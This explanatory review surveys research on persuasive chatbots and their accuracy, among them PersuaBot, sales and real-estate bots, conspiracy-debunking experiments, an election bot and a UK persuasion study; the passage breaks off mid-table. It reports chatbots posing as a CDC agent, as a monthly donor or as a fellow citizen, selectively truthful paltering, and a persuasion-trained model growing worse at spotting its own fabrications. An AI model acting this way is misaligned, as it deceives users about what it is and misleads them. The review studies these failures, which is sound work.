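PersuaBot retrieved its facts from the websites of Save the Children, Japan's national tourism organisation and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In the charity and travel tasks, it therefore checked its claims against promotional material from the organisation it was promoting. The 94.3% measures whether claims were supported by these sources, not whether they were true. For example, the claim that Save the Children has saved more than a billion children counts as supported because it matches the charity's own website.

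This matters most when a user raises doubts about the organisation itself. One real user had heard of donations being misused and asked how they could be sure theirs wouldn't be. PersuaBot cited the charity's audited accounts and said 85% of its spending in the 2021 financial year went to programmes. After several more questions, the user said they intended to donate. The figure may well be right, but a charity's website is an unlikely place to find criticism of the charity. To get fairer answers, a builder would have to add independent sources.

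PersuaBot adds to the problem by searching for facts that serve a persuasive purpose, such as an inspiring story about a child, rather than for what a typical donation achieves. Even if every detail about Maha and Maya is correct, their story could lead a donor to overestimate what a donation will do. Replacing an invented story with a real one prevents fabrication but does little to prevent paltering.

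The check doesn't cover opinions, as the researchers acknowledge, and it can also miss statements the chatbot makes about itself. The instructions for the health task described the model as a CDC agent, and it presented itself as one to a user who distrusted doctors. The study's honesty rating covered only whether a chatbot pretended to be human. The hand-built persuader scored badly on it, partly because it told users that it donated to the charity every month.

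The persuasiveness scores measure how persuasive a chatbot seemed, not how far it changed anyone's mind. The workers were role-playing and gave no money.

The ratings also did not penalize the chatbots for convincing falsehoods. Judges of the simulated conversations were told to ignore factual accuracy, and the researchers note that the real users assumed the chatbots were accurate. Furumai and colleagues argue that inventions like Maria are "catastrophic" for persuasion when people discover them, because they destroy trust. Their experiment did not test this, so it may understate the advantage of an accurate persuader.

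### Retrieval-based persuaders since PersuaBot

GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 are now old, but newer systems combine persuasion with retrieval. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) measured what people bought in a trial of Javo, a sales chatbot, on 100 shopping, travel and service websites between May and September 2026. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and the paper does not report an independent statistical review.

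The trial assigned 14.8 million visitors at random. Most were assigned either to one of two chatbots, Javo and one based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, or to no chatbot. Both chatbots searched the site's catalogue, prices and policies. A filter checked any prices, discounts and policy statements in a draft reply against the site's data before the visitor saw it. Javo's training also included 34,000 examples that taught it rules such as not making claims that are absent from the catalogue.

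Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of the GPT-5.2 chatbot's. Revenue per visitor was 10% higher with Javo than with no chatbot (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Among visitors who sent a message, those who talked to Javo were 21.6% more likely in relative terms to buy, book or become a sales lead than those who talked to the GPT-5.2 chatbot. Javo's higher sales are more likely due to its training on millions of commercial conversations than to its accuracy.

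These error rates are far lower than PersuaBot's, but the two sets of rates are not comparable. Tannenbaum counted messages, while Furumai and colleagues counted claims, so messages without claims lower Javo's rate. Catalogue facts such as prices are also easier to check than stories about a charity's work.

The trial can't show whether the filter reduced sales, because both chatbots had it. A separate test with simulated customers suggests that the training examples had little or no effect on Javo's selling. The full version scored 7.01 out of 10 for selling and a version trained without the examples scored 7.13, a difference within the margin of error. The examples made Javo much better at following rules. On a test of customer-service tasks governed by store policy, the full version completed 73% of the tasks, compared with 58% for the version trained without them.

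*AI-Salesman* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence about resistant customers, from a telemarketing chatbot. This chatbot takes its strategies from a library of scripts based on successful calls, whereas PersuaBot lets the model choose the strategy and retrieves the facts. GPT-4 scored the telemarketing chatbot's factual correctness from 1 to 10 in six parts of a sales call. The chatbot scored 7.87 for analysing the customer's business but only 4.65 for handling objections, its lowest score. The untrained model also did worst on objections, with 3.92.

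These scores are a model's judgements, not counts of false claims, but they suggest that accuracy is harder to maintain when a customer pushes back. The full system scored higher overall for handling objections than a version with only ordinary training on sales dialogues (6.00 versus 5.24), but its factual score was almost the same (4.65 versus 4.64). In a blind test, thirty sales professionals playing customers still preferred the full system to the untrained model in 88.5% of comparisons.

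Tailoring can also weaken a guardrail by design. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, describes AI Realtor, which writes property descriptions for individual buyers. The system estimates from a home's recorded details how strongly it has qualities such as bright rooms, on a scale from 0 to 1. Normally it may advertise a quality only if the estimate is at least 0.5. For a tailored description, the rule becomes:

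estimate + c × (buyer's rating − baseline rating) ≥ 0.5

The buyer's rating is how much they care about the quality, and c sets how strongly the description is tailored to them. Suppose a flat scores 0.4 for bright rooms. An ordinary description would leave brightness out, but if a buyer's preference for light adds 0.15, the total reaches 0.55 and the system may advertise it. The system therefore needs less evidence to claim that a home has a quality when the buyer cares more about it.

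About 100 Illinois residents who knew Chicago's housing market compared pairs of property descriptions, and AI Realtor's had a 70% win rate against those by professional estate agents. Yang reports that AI Realtor's descriptions were about as accurate as the agents'. However, the accuracy check used each property's recorded details, so it could catch a wrong number of bedrooms but not a dim flat described as bright.

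Researchers have also applied retrieval to debate. *R-Debater* (2025) reports that a system drawing on a store of arguments beat other LLM-based debaters on factual accuracy and persuasive quality. The system in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) retrieves arguments by function, such as attacks for a rebuttal, and by political alignment. Like PersuaBot's search for inspiring stories, this method finds material that suits the persuader's case.

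PersuaBot also uses the same model to write the draft and check it, a weakness that matters for newer systems. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) examined a model during training that rewarded it for using a set of evidence to persuade a judge. The researchers showed the model claims it had fabricated and asked whether they were true. The model recognised that some were unsupported by the evidence but missed others, and it became worse at recognising its fabrications as training went on. A builder who trains a model to persuade, as Zhang and colleagues and Tannenbaum did, would be wise to have a different model check its claims.

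## Debunking conversations: tailored rebuttals with and without a prepared fact base

PersuaBot checks its drafts because models tend to invent facts when prompted to persuade. One of the best-known persuasion experiments, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, 2024), had no such check. It recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and used GPT-4 Turbo to try to talk most of them out of it. A fact-checker still found almost nothing wrong in a sample of the model's claims.

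### The 2024 experiment

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. The model condensed this into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The software then gave the model the participant's reasons and rating and instructed it to persuade the participant that the theory was unsupported. After three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average, the participant rated the sentence again. People in the control group talked to the same model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats are better than dogs.

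The model answered each person's own reasons, so two believers in the same theory could get different rebuttals. The Los Angeles Times' *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024) describes a participant who thought Princess Diana's killers wanted to free Prince Charles to remarry. The model pointed out that Charles did not remarry until nearly eight years after the crash.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, and belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group the first time and 12.3 points more the second. In the first run, 27% of the people the model argued with (the treatment group) ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. When the researchers surveyed this treatment group again after ten days and two months, they found no significant change since the end of the conversation. About a third of participants had dropped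 out by two months, but those in the treatment group who left had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed.

### Why an unguarded model was so accurate

To check the model's facts, the researchers took example conversations from each of the 11 major groups of theories and hired a professional fact-checker to assess all 128 claims in them. The fact-checker rated 127 claims true, one misleading and none false.

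Apart from its training, the model had nothing to keep it accurate. It could not browse the web, and its prompt included instructions to "very effectively persuade" the participant and to use simple language, but did not mention accuracy. Many of the theories, however, concerned old events that investigators, journalists and historians had examined at length, which made accuracy easier because the model's training data would have included much of their work. The most common subject was the assassination of President Kennedy in 1963. In the WikiChat tests, too, GPT-4's memory was far more reliable on popular topics than on obscure ones.

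The model also usually argued for the side with better evidence, so it could persuade people without inventing anything. A model arguing for a conspiracy theory, as in some later experiments, doesn't have that advantage.

The audit probably slightly overstates the model's accuracy. The software that sorted the theories could not place 29% of them in any group, so the fact-checker saw none of the most unusual ones, which the model was likely to know least about. Even if the 128 claims had been a random sample, finding one fault would be consistent with a true fault rate of up to about 4%. The researchers also cited a benchmark in which 2.5% of GPT-4 Turbo's claims were hallucinations, but that benchmark tested summaries of a supplied text, an easier task than recalling facts from memory.

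About 1% of participants in the second run named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control programme. The model had the same instruction to argue against these. Belief did not fall among these participants, though there were too few of them to measure the effect precisely. The paper gives no accuracy figure for their conversations, in which it would have been hardest to both tell the truth and follow the instruction.

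Tailored text also sometimes supported the belief it was meant to oppose, an error the fact-checker was not looking for. In part of the second run, the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to write a petition against each participant's theory, and later had crowd workers judge the results. Only 199 of the 404 petitions opposed the theory in the judgment of most raters. For one person who thought the government was hiding aliens, the model wrote a petition calling for more government openness about aliens. A petition can support a theory in this way without making any false claims.

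### Building a fact base for breaking news

A model's training data does not cover events that happened after its training ended. According to The Star's *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their conspiracy theory beliefs* (2024), the psychologists Bence Bago and Jean-François Bonnefon, who were not on the team, asked whether the method would work on a theory so new that few facts were available.

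Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this after two shootings. The first experiment began three days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. It used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and included 472 people who believed, or seemed to believe, a conspiracy theory about the attack. The second began six days after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and used Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1,042 such people.

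The researchers compiled a fact base from reports by major news organisations and put it in the system prompt. This is simpler than RAG, because the model has every fact in front of it for every reply and no search can miss one. It works only when the facts are few enough to fit. In the Trump experiment the fact base was the model's only source on the shooting, and it covered three kinds of information:

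- **Confirmed facts**, such as the gunman's age and job, the timeline, the victims, and the security failures that let him reach the roof.
- **Debunked claims**, such as false identifications of the gunman and the theory that the shooting was staged.
- **Open questions**, above all the gunman's motive.

Listing debunked claims separately from open questions helps the model answer a rumour directly, without improvising a rebuttal, and avoid sounding certain about what is still unresolved. The researchers advise anyone repeating the method to confirm facts across several major outlets, include rumours from both political sides, list a claim as debunked only if someone has published a debunking, and record when the information was compiled.

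The paper says both fact bases include all three categories, but the prompt it prints for the Kirk experiment contains no debunked claims. That prompt describes the shooting and the arrest, and notes that the authorities had not explained the suspect's motive and that his ideology was uncertain.

Gemini 2.5 Pro could also search the web, with the instruction "Please only use web search to verify factual information," presumably so it could check details without picking up rumours. This limit was only an instruction, so it depended on the model following it. The same prompt also included instructions to be ambitious and make the strongest case possible.

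### Belief change against two controls

The researchers assigned half the participants to a debunking conversation of at least five rounds. A quarter debated cats and dogs with the model, and a quarter read a static list of 15 sourced, fact-checked items about the shooting. The table shows how much further each measure moved in the debunking group than in each of the other two groups, in points on a 0 to 100 scale. An asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant.

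| Measure | Trump: vs pet debate | Trump: vs fact list | Kirk: vs pet debate | Kirk: vs fact list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the participant's own theory | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.5 | −6.5 |
| Belief in a cover-up or conspiracy | −7.0 | −3.2* | −7.5 | −5.9 |
| Belief in hidden or undisclosed factors | −7.6 | −4.5 | −7.6 | −6.2 |
| Trust in the official explanation | +2.4* | −0.1* | +5.1 | +2.2* |

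The conversations worked, but their effect on people's own theories was about half as large as in 2024. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and different rules for who counted as a believer.

The Kirk results are more secure than the Trump results. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during the debunking conversation and nobody quit while reading the list. The researchers counted those who quit as unchanged, but under the least favourable assumptions about them, the conversation's advantage over the list could be zero. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation keeps its advantage over the list on all three belief measures even under the least favourable assumptions.

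In both experiments, the researchers followed up by asking about later events, so they did not test whether people's beliefs about the original shooting stayed lower. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people from the debunking group were less likely than the others to think the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, the conversation made no difference to beliefs about a mass shooting at a Michigan church.

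GPT-4o argued differently when it had fewer facts to use. It sorted the sentences in its own messages by type of argument. In the Trump conversations, the share that used evidence or logic was about 10 percentage points lower than in conversations about older theories, while the share that stressed how much was still unknown was 7 points higher and the share about relying on credible sources was 6 points higher. The exact figures are doubtful, because human coders agreed with only half of GPT-4o's labels for sentences about unknowns. Even so, the pattern suggests a use for the list of open questions. When WikiChat finds no evidence, it says it isn't sure and the conversation stalls, but a debunking chatbot can truthfully say that nobody knows the motive yet and that missing evidence doesn't prove there was a plot.

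### What the static list shows about tailoring

The list alone lowered people's belief in their own theory by only 1.4 points more than the pet debate did in the Trump experiment and 1.0 points more in the Kirk experiment, and both differences could be due to chance. The Kirk list repeats the model's fact base almost word for word, so both groups had the same core facts available, but only the people who discussed them with the model changed their minds by much.

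The gap of about six points reflects the combined value of tailoring, argument and conversation, not tailoring alone. The list described the shooting without arguing against any theory, while the model argued throughout and could draw on its general knowledge and, in the Kirk experiment, on web search. The Trump list also left out the debunked claims available to the model.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) separate some of these ingredients by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The study returned to older conspiracy theories, with 2,193 participants. In one version, GPT-5.2 answered the participant's reasons in a single message, and the participant could not reply. This kept an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on back-and-forth. Neither paper tested a generic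 rebuttal that argues against the theory without addressing the person's own reasons, so neither shows how much tailoring itself adds.

A tailored conversation also needs facts. When the researchers told GPT-4 to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, it used stories, analogies and emotional appeals, and belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. A guardrail that removes most of a debunking chatbot's facts would probably make it much less persuasive.

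When GPT-4 was told to keep its messages as short as possible while still being persuasive, it used about half as many words and made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. Belief fell by 13.8 points, at least as much as with the standard version once chance is taken into account. Asking for shorter replies could therefore reduce the number of false claims, provided that accuracy stays the same. The researchers did not check this. They extracted about 58,000 claims from the two experiments and sorted them by type, such as specific empirical claims and moral judgements, but did not rate their truth.

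### What hand-picked facts leave untested

In 34 conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro told people that Charlie Kirk had not been killed, even though the correct fact base in its system prompt described his death in detail. The model's training data predated his death, but it could have confirmed the death with a search.

The mistake was more common with people who had expressed no conspiracy belief. They accounted for 27 of the 34 conversations, a rate of nearly 6% among the roughly 470 such people in the debunking group. The other seven were with the group's 530 believers, a rate of 1.3%. One possible explanation is that the model, instructed to debunk something, debunked the news itself when a user offered no conspiracy theory. If so, builders should test debunking chatbots on people without conspiracy beliefs as well as on believers.

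These errors barely affected the results. When Costello, Rabb and colleagues excluded the 34 conversations, no estimate of belief change moved by more than 0.12 points. Even a glaring factual error is therefore hard to detect from how well a chatbot changes minds, at least when the error is rare. The researchers found this one by having a language model search the transcripts for it. They report no claim-by-claim audit of either experiment, so we don't know how often the model made smaller mistakes or went beyond its fact base.

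We also don't know how much the fact base helped. Every debunking conversation in the two experiments used one, so we can't compare their accuracy or persuasiveness with that of conversations without one. The researchers also did the hardest work by hand, choosing the sources, deciding which claims counted as confirmed, and leaving out what they considered irrelevant. It is unclear whether software could do this reliably within hours of an event. In the 2024 experiment, people could bring any theory they liked, so no team could have prepared a fact base for each one.

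A hand-built fact base also goes out of date quickly. The paper cites an Al Jazeera article about how the suspect's text messages were feeding new conspiracy theories, published on 18 September 2025, the last day of the Kirk experiment. The printed fact base does not mention those messages. If a participant had raised them, the reply would have depended on the model searching for them.

A deeper problem with deciding in advance what the chatbot should argue is that the truth may not be known. The gunman's motive in the Trump shooting was unknown at the time and still unclear when the researchers wrote their paper. Someone who agreed that there were "hidden or undisclosed factors" behind the attack may have meant only that the motive was unknown. The conversation lowered agreement with this statement by 7.6 points, which is not obviously a gain in accuracy.

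The researchers accept that an unfolding event might involve a real conspiracy. In that case, they would expect and hope that debunking fails, as long as evidence of the conspiracy is available. But that evidence may take months to emerge, and a fact base compiled in the first week would probably not contain it.

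## A news-based bot tailored to each participant's profile

In an experiment around the 2024 US presidential election, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) decided in advance whether each statement under discussion was true, then had software find supporting facts in news articles. In the experiments on the two shootings, by contrast, researchers prepared the facts and the model worked out how to answer each person's theory. The election bot also tailored its replies to a profile of each participant's age, politics, personality and other traits, whereas the debunking chatbots responded to what people wrote.

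### From a profile to a four-sentence reply

The bot used ChatGPT and produced each reply in four steps.

1. **Predict preferences.** Participants gave details such as their age, race, education, party and occupation, and answered ten personality questions. Software grouped them with similar people and used that group's preferences to predict which news outlets and which style of argument would suit them. Streaming services recommend films in much the same way.
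2. **Search the news.** The bot looked for relevant articles in a store of more than 70,000 from 2023 and 2024, taking the predicted outlets into account. The researchers classed four of the ten outlets as left-leaning (the New York Times, CNN, the Washington Post and MSNBC), three as centrist (AP News, the BBC and The Economist) and three as right-leaning (Fox News, the New York Post and the Washington Examiner).
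3. **Summarise.** The model condensed the articles into three or four sentences, with instructions to keep the name of each source and drop anything irrelevant.
4. **Restyle.** A second prompt told the model to write as an "informed citizen" persuading another citizen, in the first person and in no more than four sentences. Depending on the predicted style, it had to emphasise the credibility of the news sources, empathy towards the reader or the impact of the evidence.

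One true statement was that in January 2023 the US began accepting people each month from Cuba, Haiti, Nicaragua and Venezuela under a humanitarian programme. One reader got a reply that cited AP News and praised its reputation. Another got a reply that began by acknowledging that migration can feel overwhelming, and named no news outlet.

### A verdict supplied in advance

The strongest guardrail is in the third step, where the prompt tells the model whether the statement is true or false before asking for any facts. The researchers based these verdicts on government statistics, Gallup polls and the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and FactCheck.org. As long as the verdict was right and the model followed the prompt, the bot could not take the wrong side, though its supporting details could still be wrong.

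In the 2024 debunking experiment, the model was instructed to argue against every theory, including the few that were true. This bot avoided that problem because each statement had its own verdict, and it argued for the four of the twelve statements that were true.

But the method works only if the operator knows the statement beforehand and can label it simply true or false. One statement the researchers labelled false was that New York City had been housing illegal immigrants in luxury hotels. The city did shelter migrants in hotels, so the verdict depends on the word "luxury". A model given only the label "false" might also deny that the city used hotels at all.

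A language model can give faulty reasons for a correct verdict. In *MisinfoEval*, Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the right verdict on 373 news headlines and asked it to explain each verdict from memory. A master's student from outside the team judged that 24% of the explanations used erroneous reasoning. The headlines were relatively clear-cut, because the researchers had left out those that were misleading rather than true or false.

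The second guardrail is the article store, which gives the bot real articles to retrieve and so should make it much less likely to invent them. In *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), models received similar prompts and the same list of ten outlets but had to recall articles from memory, and they struggled to base their responses on real news sources.

None of the four steps checks the finished reply against the articles. WikiChat and PersuaBot at least check the model's claims before writing the final version. This bot's prompts neither forbid it to add facts nor specify what to do if the articles contain nothing useful.

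Restyling can also hide a lack of evidence. In the test without an article store, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote that it had no internet access and could not link to specific articles. The restyled reply left this out and ended with "Reliable sources like the US Census Bureau confirm this."

Models also overstate what their documents contain. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested three AI tools on a reporting task with 300 documents about TikTok litigation and policy. They found at least one hallucination in 40% of the outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini, and in 13% of those from NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with documents. In most of the errors, the tools described sources in ways the documents didn't support or turned one person's opinion into a general statement, rather than inventing names or numbers. A prompt to emphasise the credibility of the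 sources seems likely to encourage unsupported descriptions of them.

### Belief change in a small network

Each of the experiment's 1,265 participants went through three rounds on one topic: immigration, inflation, fuel and oil, or overpopulation. In each round, they rated how much they believed a statement on a five-point scale and explained why. They then read three other people's ratings and explanations, and rated the statement again. At the end of each round, they chose three people to follow, who became more likely to appear in later rounds.

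In the control group, the other three were all participants. In the treatment group, the bot replaced one of them in every round and always gave the correct rating.

People in the treatment group moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.10 in the control group. The benefit was similar for true statements (0.34 against 0.11) and false ones (0.37 against 0.09). People in the treatment group chose to follow the bot, and the other participants they followed held more accurate beliefs than those followed in the control group. People shifted by 0.47 points in rounds when they followed the bot and 0.21 when they did not, but they may have followed it because it had just convinced them.

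One table in the preprint appears to swap the two groups' labels, and the demographic table adds up to 1,324 people instead of 1,265. But the main finding looks secure, because the supplement's separate results for true and false statements, and for different kinds of topic, all show the larger shift in the treatment group.

The cause of the shift is much less clear. The bot differed from the participant it replaced by being right every time, writing fluently, citing the news and tailoring its replies. The experiment had no untailored bot for comparison, so it can't show how much tailoring contributed. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that two larger studies attributed chatbots' persuasiveness to the information they supplied, not to tailoring.

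The verdict alone may account for much of the effect. In a study by Gabriel and colleagues, people's accuracy in judging headlines rose by 24 percentage points when they saw a label reading only "true" or "false". Adding a stock sentence saying that an AI model had verified or refuted the claim raised the gain to 39 points, and GPT-4's specific explanations raised it to 42. The stock sentence was almost as effective as the explanations, even though it contained no facts about the headline. If people responded to the election bot in the same way, errors in its supporting details would hardly have affected the results.

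One finding counts against tailoring by news source. People shifted more when the bot cited outlets of different political leanings than when its sources all leaned the same way. Choosing articles to suit a person's preferred outlets makes such a mixture less likely, and it occurred in only 241 of the 1,203 cases the researchers compared. However, they did not assign the mixture at random, so people may have shifted more because facts that both left-leaning and right-leaning outlets report are better established.

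### Errors in the published replies

Proma, Pate and colleagues report no claim-by-claim audit of the bot. Their laboratory, ROC HCI, gives two scores for the system on its website, but neither measures accuracy. A GPT-4o-mini judge rated the bot's persuasiveness at 3.99 out of 5, and the bot's responses had an average similarity of 0.538, where 1 would mean they were all alike. The supplement prints eight of the bot's replies, and several have faults that a correct verdict could not prevent.

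In the simplest error, a reply confirms that petrol is most expensive in California and the West Coast states but wrongly lists Hawaii as a West Coast state.

In another reply, the bot used irrelevant evidence against the statement that US population trends had never recovered since COVID in 2020, which the researchers had labelled false. It cited AP News on the decline of the pandemic and growing immunity, then treated the end of the public health emergency as a sign that population trends had recovered, confusing recovery from a disease with population growth.

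GPT-4o-mini gave better evidence when it responded to the same statement from memory, in the test without an article store. It wrote that the population had grown by 1.2 million between 2021 and 2022, although it also cited a New York Times headline that may not exist. The article store gave the election bot a real source to cite, but the search or the summary failed to produce a fact that settled the question.

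A second reply printed beside the population statement rebuts a different statement, that only ten states gained population in 2023. This mismatch may be an error in the table, not in the bot. The reply also mentions that national population growth has slowed, which could make the original statement seem more plausible.

The verdict confirmed only that the humanitarian programme existed, but the bot's empathy-focused reply also argued that "embracing this program" would reinforce "our values of compassion". Tailoring had turned a factual confirmation into support for a policy. A claim-level check would probably miss this, because an appeal to values can't be fact-checked.

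Eight selected replies can't show how common such faults were. The belief ratings can't show it either. A participant who rejected the population statement because the pandemic had ended would still count as moving towards the truth.

### The bot as a fellow citizen

The bot's first-person voice raises a separate question of honesty. It wrote as one citizen to another, referred to "our values", and appeared under a player number like everyone else's. The researchers told participants beforehand that a bot might be present, and told them more afterwards. In the exit survey, 51% of the treatment group, who had met the bot, thought they had interacted with bots, compared with 22% of the control group.

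This kind of deception may not be necessary. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which belief change did not depend on whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a person. A builder could therefore probably label the bot as an AI and drop the citizen role without losing much of the effect.

### A test that would isolate tailoring

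To test whether tailoring makes the bot less accurate, researchers would need to generate tailored and untailored replies to the same statements, using the same verdicts and model, and check every reply for accuracy. This comparison needs no new participants, because the system can write replies for profiles it already has.

The bot tailors both its choice of articles and its style, so the test should vary them separately. That gives four versions of each reply:

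- articles from a balanced set of outlets, in a neutral style
- articles from the person's preferred outlets, in a neutral style
- articles from a balanced set of outlets, in the person's preferred style
- articles from the person's preferred outlets, in the person's preferred style

The two balanced versions should use the same articles, and so should the two versions with preferred outlets. Any difference within a pair would then come from the writing, not the search.

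The closest existing check comes from a news app. In *News Customization with AI*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o models to summarise Associated Press stories and rewrite the summaries with a different slant, tone or level of difficulty. Across 59,092 article versions, they compared the core facts in each rewrite with those in the regular summary to find facts that the rewrite left out or added.

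| Rewrite | Summary's core facts kept (%) | Rewrite's core facts supported by the summary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 96.8 | 95.9 |
| Liberal | 98.0 | 95.8 |
| Facts only | 96.2 | 95.8 |
| More positive | 91.3 | 95.3 |
| More negative | 96.2 | 91.8 |
| Entertaining | 97.5 | 97.7 |
| Less complex | 98.2 | 99.4 |

The conservative and liberal rewrites were as factually accurate as the version meant to contain only facts. Rewrites that changed the emotional tone were less accurate. The positive ones dropped almost 9% of the core facts, and about 8% of the core facts in the negative ones had no support in the summary. This suggests that tailoring the election bot's style could reduce accuracy more than tailoring its political source, though the app that produced these rewrites was not designed to persuade anyone.

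The method would need to be stricter for a persuasive bot. Chopra and colleagues first matched facts by similarity in wording and meaning, then had a language model recheck only those without a match. The recheck could correct facts wrongly rejected in the first step, but facts wrongly accepted were never rechecked.

They also tested only core facts, and compared each rewrite with the summary instead of the original story. The framing can change a lot. In one of their examples, Republican lawmakers push back on parts of the Trump administration's reforms in the regular headline but collaborate on them in the positive version.

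A checker for the election bot should therefore extract every claim from each reply and compare it with the retrieved articles to see whether it is grounded, and with independent evidence to see whether it is true. The checker should also judge whether each claim is relevant to the statement, which would catch the reply about the pandemic. Human reviewers could recheck a sample of the claims, reworded plainly so that the style doesn't reveal which version they came from.

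The number of claims matters too, because tailoring can remove facts as well as distort them. In an example from Gabriel and colleagues, GPT-4 explained why a headline about the arrest of the health official Anthony Fauci was false. The untailored explanation mentioned Fauci's job, but the one written for a young, conservative, "uneducated" man instead offered general advice, including "Don't believe everything you read on the internet, mate." A reply like this could pass a claim check because it makes so few claims.

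If 5% of the claims in untailored replies were unsupported and tailoring raised this to 8%, researchers would need about 1,060 claims from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. In practice they would need more, because claims about the same statement tend to share errors. They would also need far more than twelve statements.

Measuring the effect on persuasion would require four groups of people. The first would read replies tailored to them, the second untailored replies, the third only the verdict, and the fourth replies tailored to someone with a different profile. If the third and fourth groups' materials are matched to the first group's statements, the fourth group can read the same texts as the first, so any difference in persuasion between those two must come from how well the replies fit the reader. In Gabriel and colleagues' experiment, people rated the helpfulness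 of explanations that fitted their profile at 2.90 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.71 for untailored ones and 2.61 for poorly fitting ones.

Measuring the effect of tailoring would require a large sample. In the treatment group of the election experiment, individual shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. If tailoring accounts for 0.05 points, a fifth of the bot's advantage over the control group, detecting it would take roughly 1,570 people per group, more than the original experiment had in total.

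A builder could already learn what to change from the cheaper accuracy test. If errors rise when the style changes but the articles stay the same, the bot needs to check its claims after the restyling step. If errors rise when the bot uses only a person's preferred outlets, it should search all ten outlets and tailor only the writing.

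## Political persuasion experiments: accuracy when a model is optimised to persuade

The election bot's designers report no audit of its claims, so their experiment can't show whether making a chatbot more persuasive makes it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues measured both persuasiveness and accuracy in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (the levers study), the source of the 466,769 scored claims described earlier. Several of the methods that made their chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate.

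### Three experiments on British politics

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, ran the study with several universities between December 2024 and May 2025. Across the three experiments, 42,357 UK adults took part a total of 76,977 times.

The study covered 707 political positions. One favoured a flat tax rate, even if it meant higher taxes for people on lower incomes. Most participants talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of one of these positions. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

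A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than GPT-4.5's own message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

### What prompting, training and tailoring added

The researchers gave each conversation one of eight prompts at random. The simplest told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or draw out their views before arguing. The information prompt told the model to lead with evidence, favour facts the person probably didn't know, and cite studies and experts. It was the most effective, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest prompt. The prompts about moral values and drawing people out moved opinion less than the simplest one.

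None of the eight prompts was truth-constrained, meaning that it told the model to use only accurate arguments. The information prompt's advantage also depends on the model. In later tests, information prompts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT less persuasive.

The second method was to train a reward model. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how persuaded the person would be at the end. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The reward model was trained only to predict persuasion, so this selection did not take accuracy into account.

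This method raised the average effect of two open Llama models by 2.3 points, from 7.3. The smaller one, Llama 3.1-8B, went from 5.9 points to 9.0, which made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points. Their developers' own training made a bigger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version.

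Tailoring was the weakest lever. The researchers tried three methods:

- adding the participant's initial rating, and their written reasons for it, to the prompt
- training the chatbot on conversations that included such information, along with details such as age, ideology and party
- giving the same information to the reward model, so that it could choose the reply most likely to persuade that person

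Tailoring added an average of 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no tailoring method added more than one point in any experiment.

This figure measures the value of knowing something about a person in advance. Even the untailored chatbots could respond to what people wrote during the conversation, so the result is compatible with the debunking experiments, in which a conversation about someone's own theory worked much better than a list of facts.

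Leaving out the user's profile would reduce the persuasive effect by about 5%. The researchers assigned tailoring at random and scored the claims in both tailored and untailored conversations, but the study doesn't report whether tailoring changed accuracy. Comparing the two groups would provide much of the accuracy test that is missing for the election bot, with tens of thousands of conversations instead of a few hundred.

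### More claims, and a larger share of them false

Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with an increase of about 0.30 points in persuasion. Across all combinations of model, prompt, training and tailoring, claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and 75% among commercial models.

The number of claims doesn't fully explain how persuasive a conversation was. In the third experiment, a prompt that stressed how many other people agreed produced 12 claims per conversation, while the simplest prompt produced about four but was slightly more persuasive.

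Overall, the checker rated 81% of the claims accurate, but accuracy fell when models were given the information prompt. The table gives the results for four models in the third experiment, first with the other seven prompts and then with the information prompt.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate (%) | Inaccurate claims per conversation | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
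| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78 → 62 | 2.0 → 10.5 | 11.8 → 15.4 |
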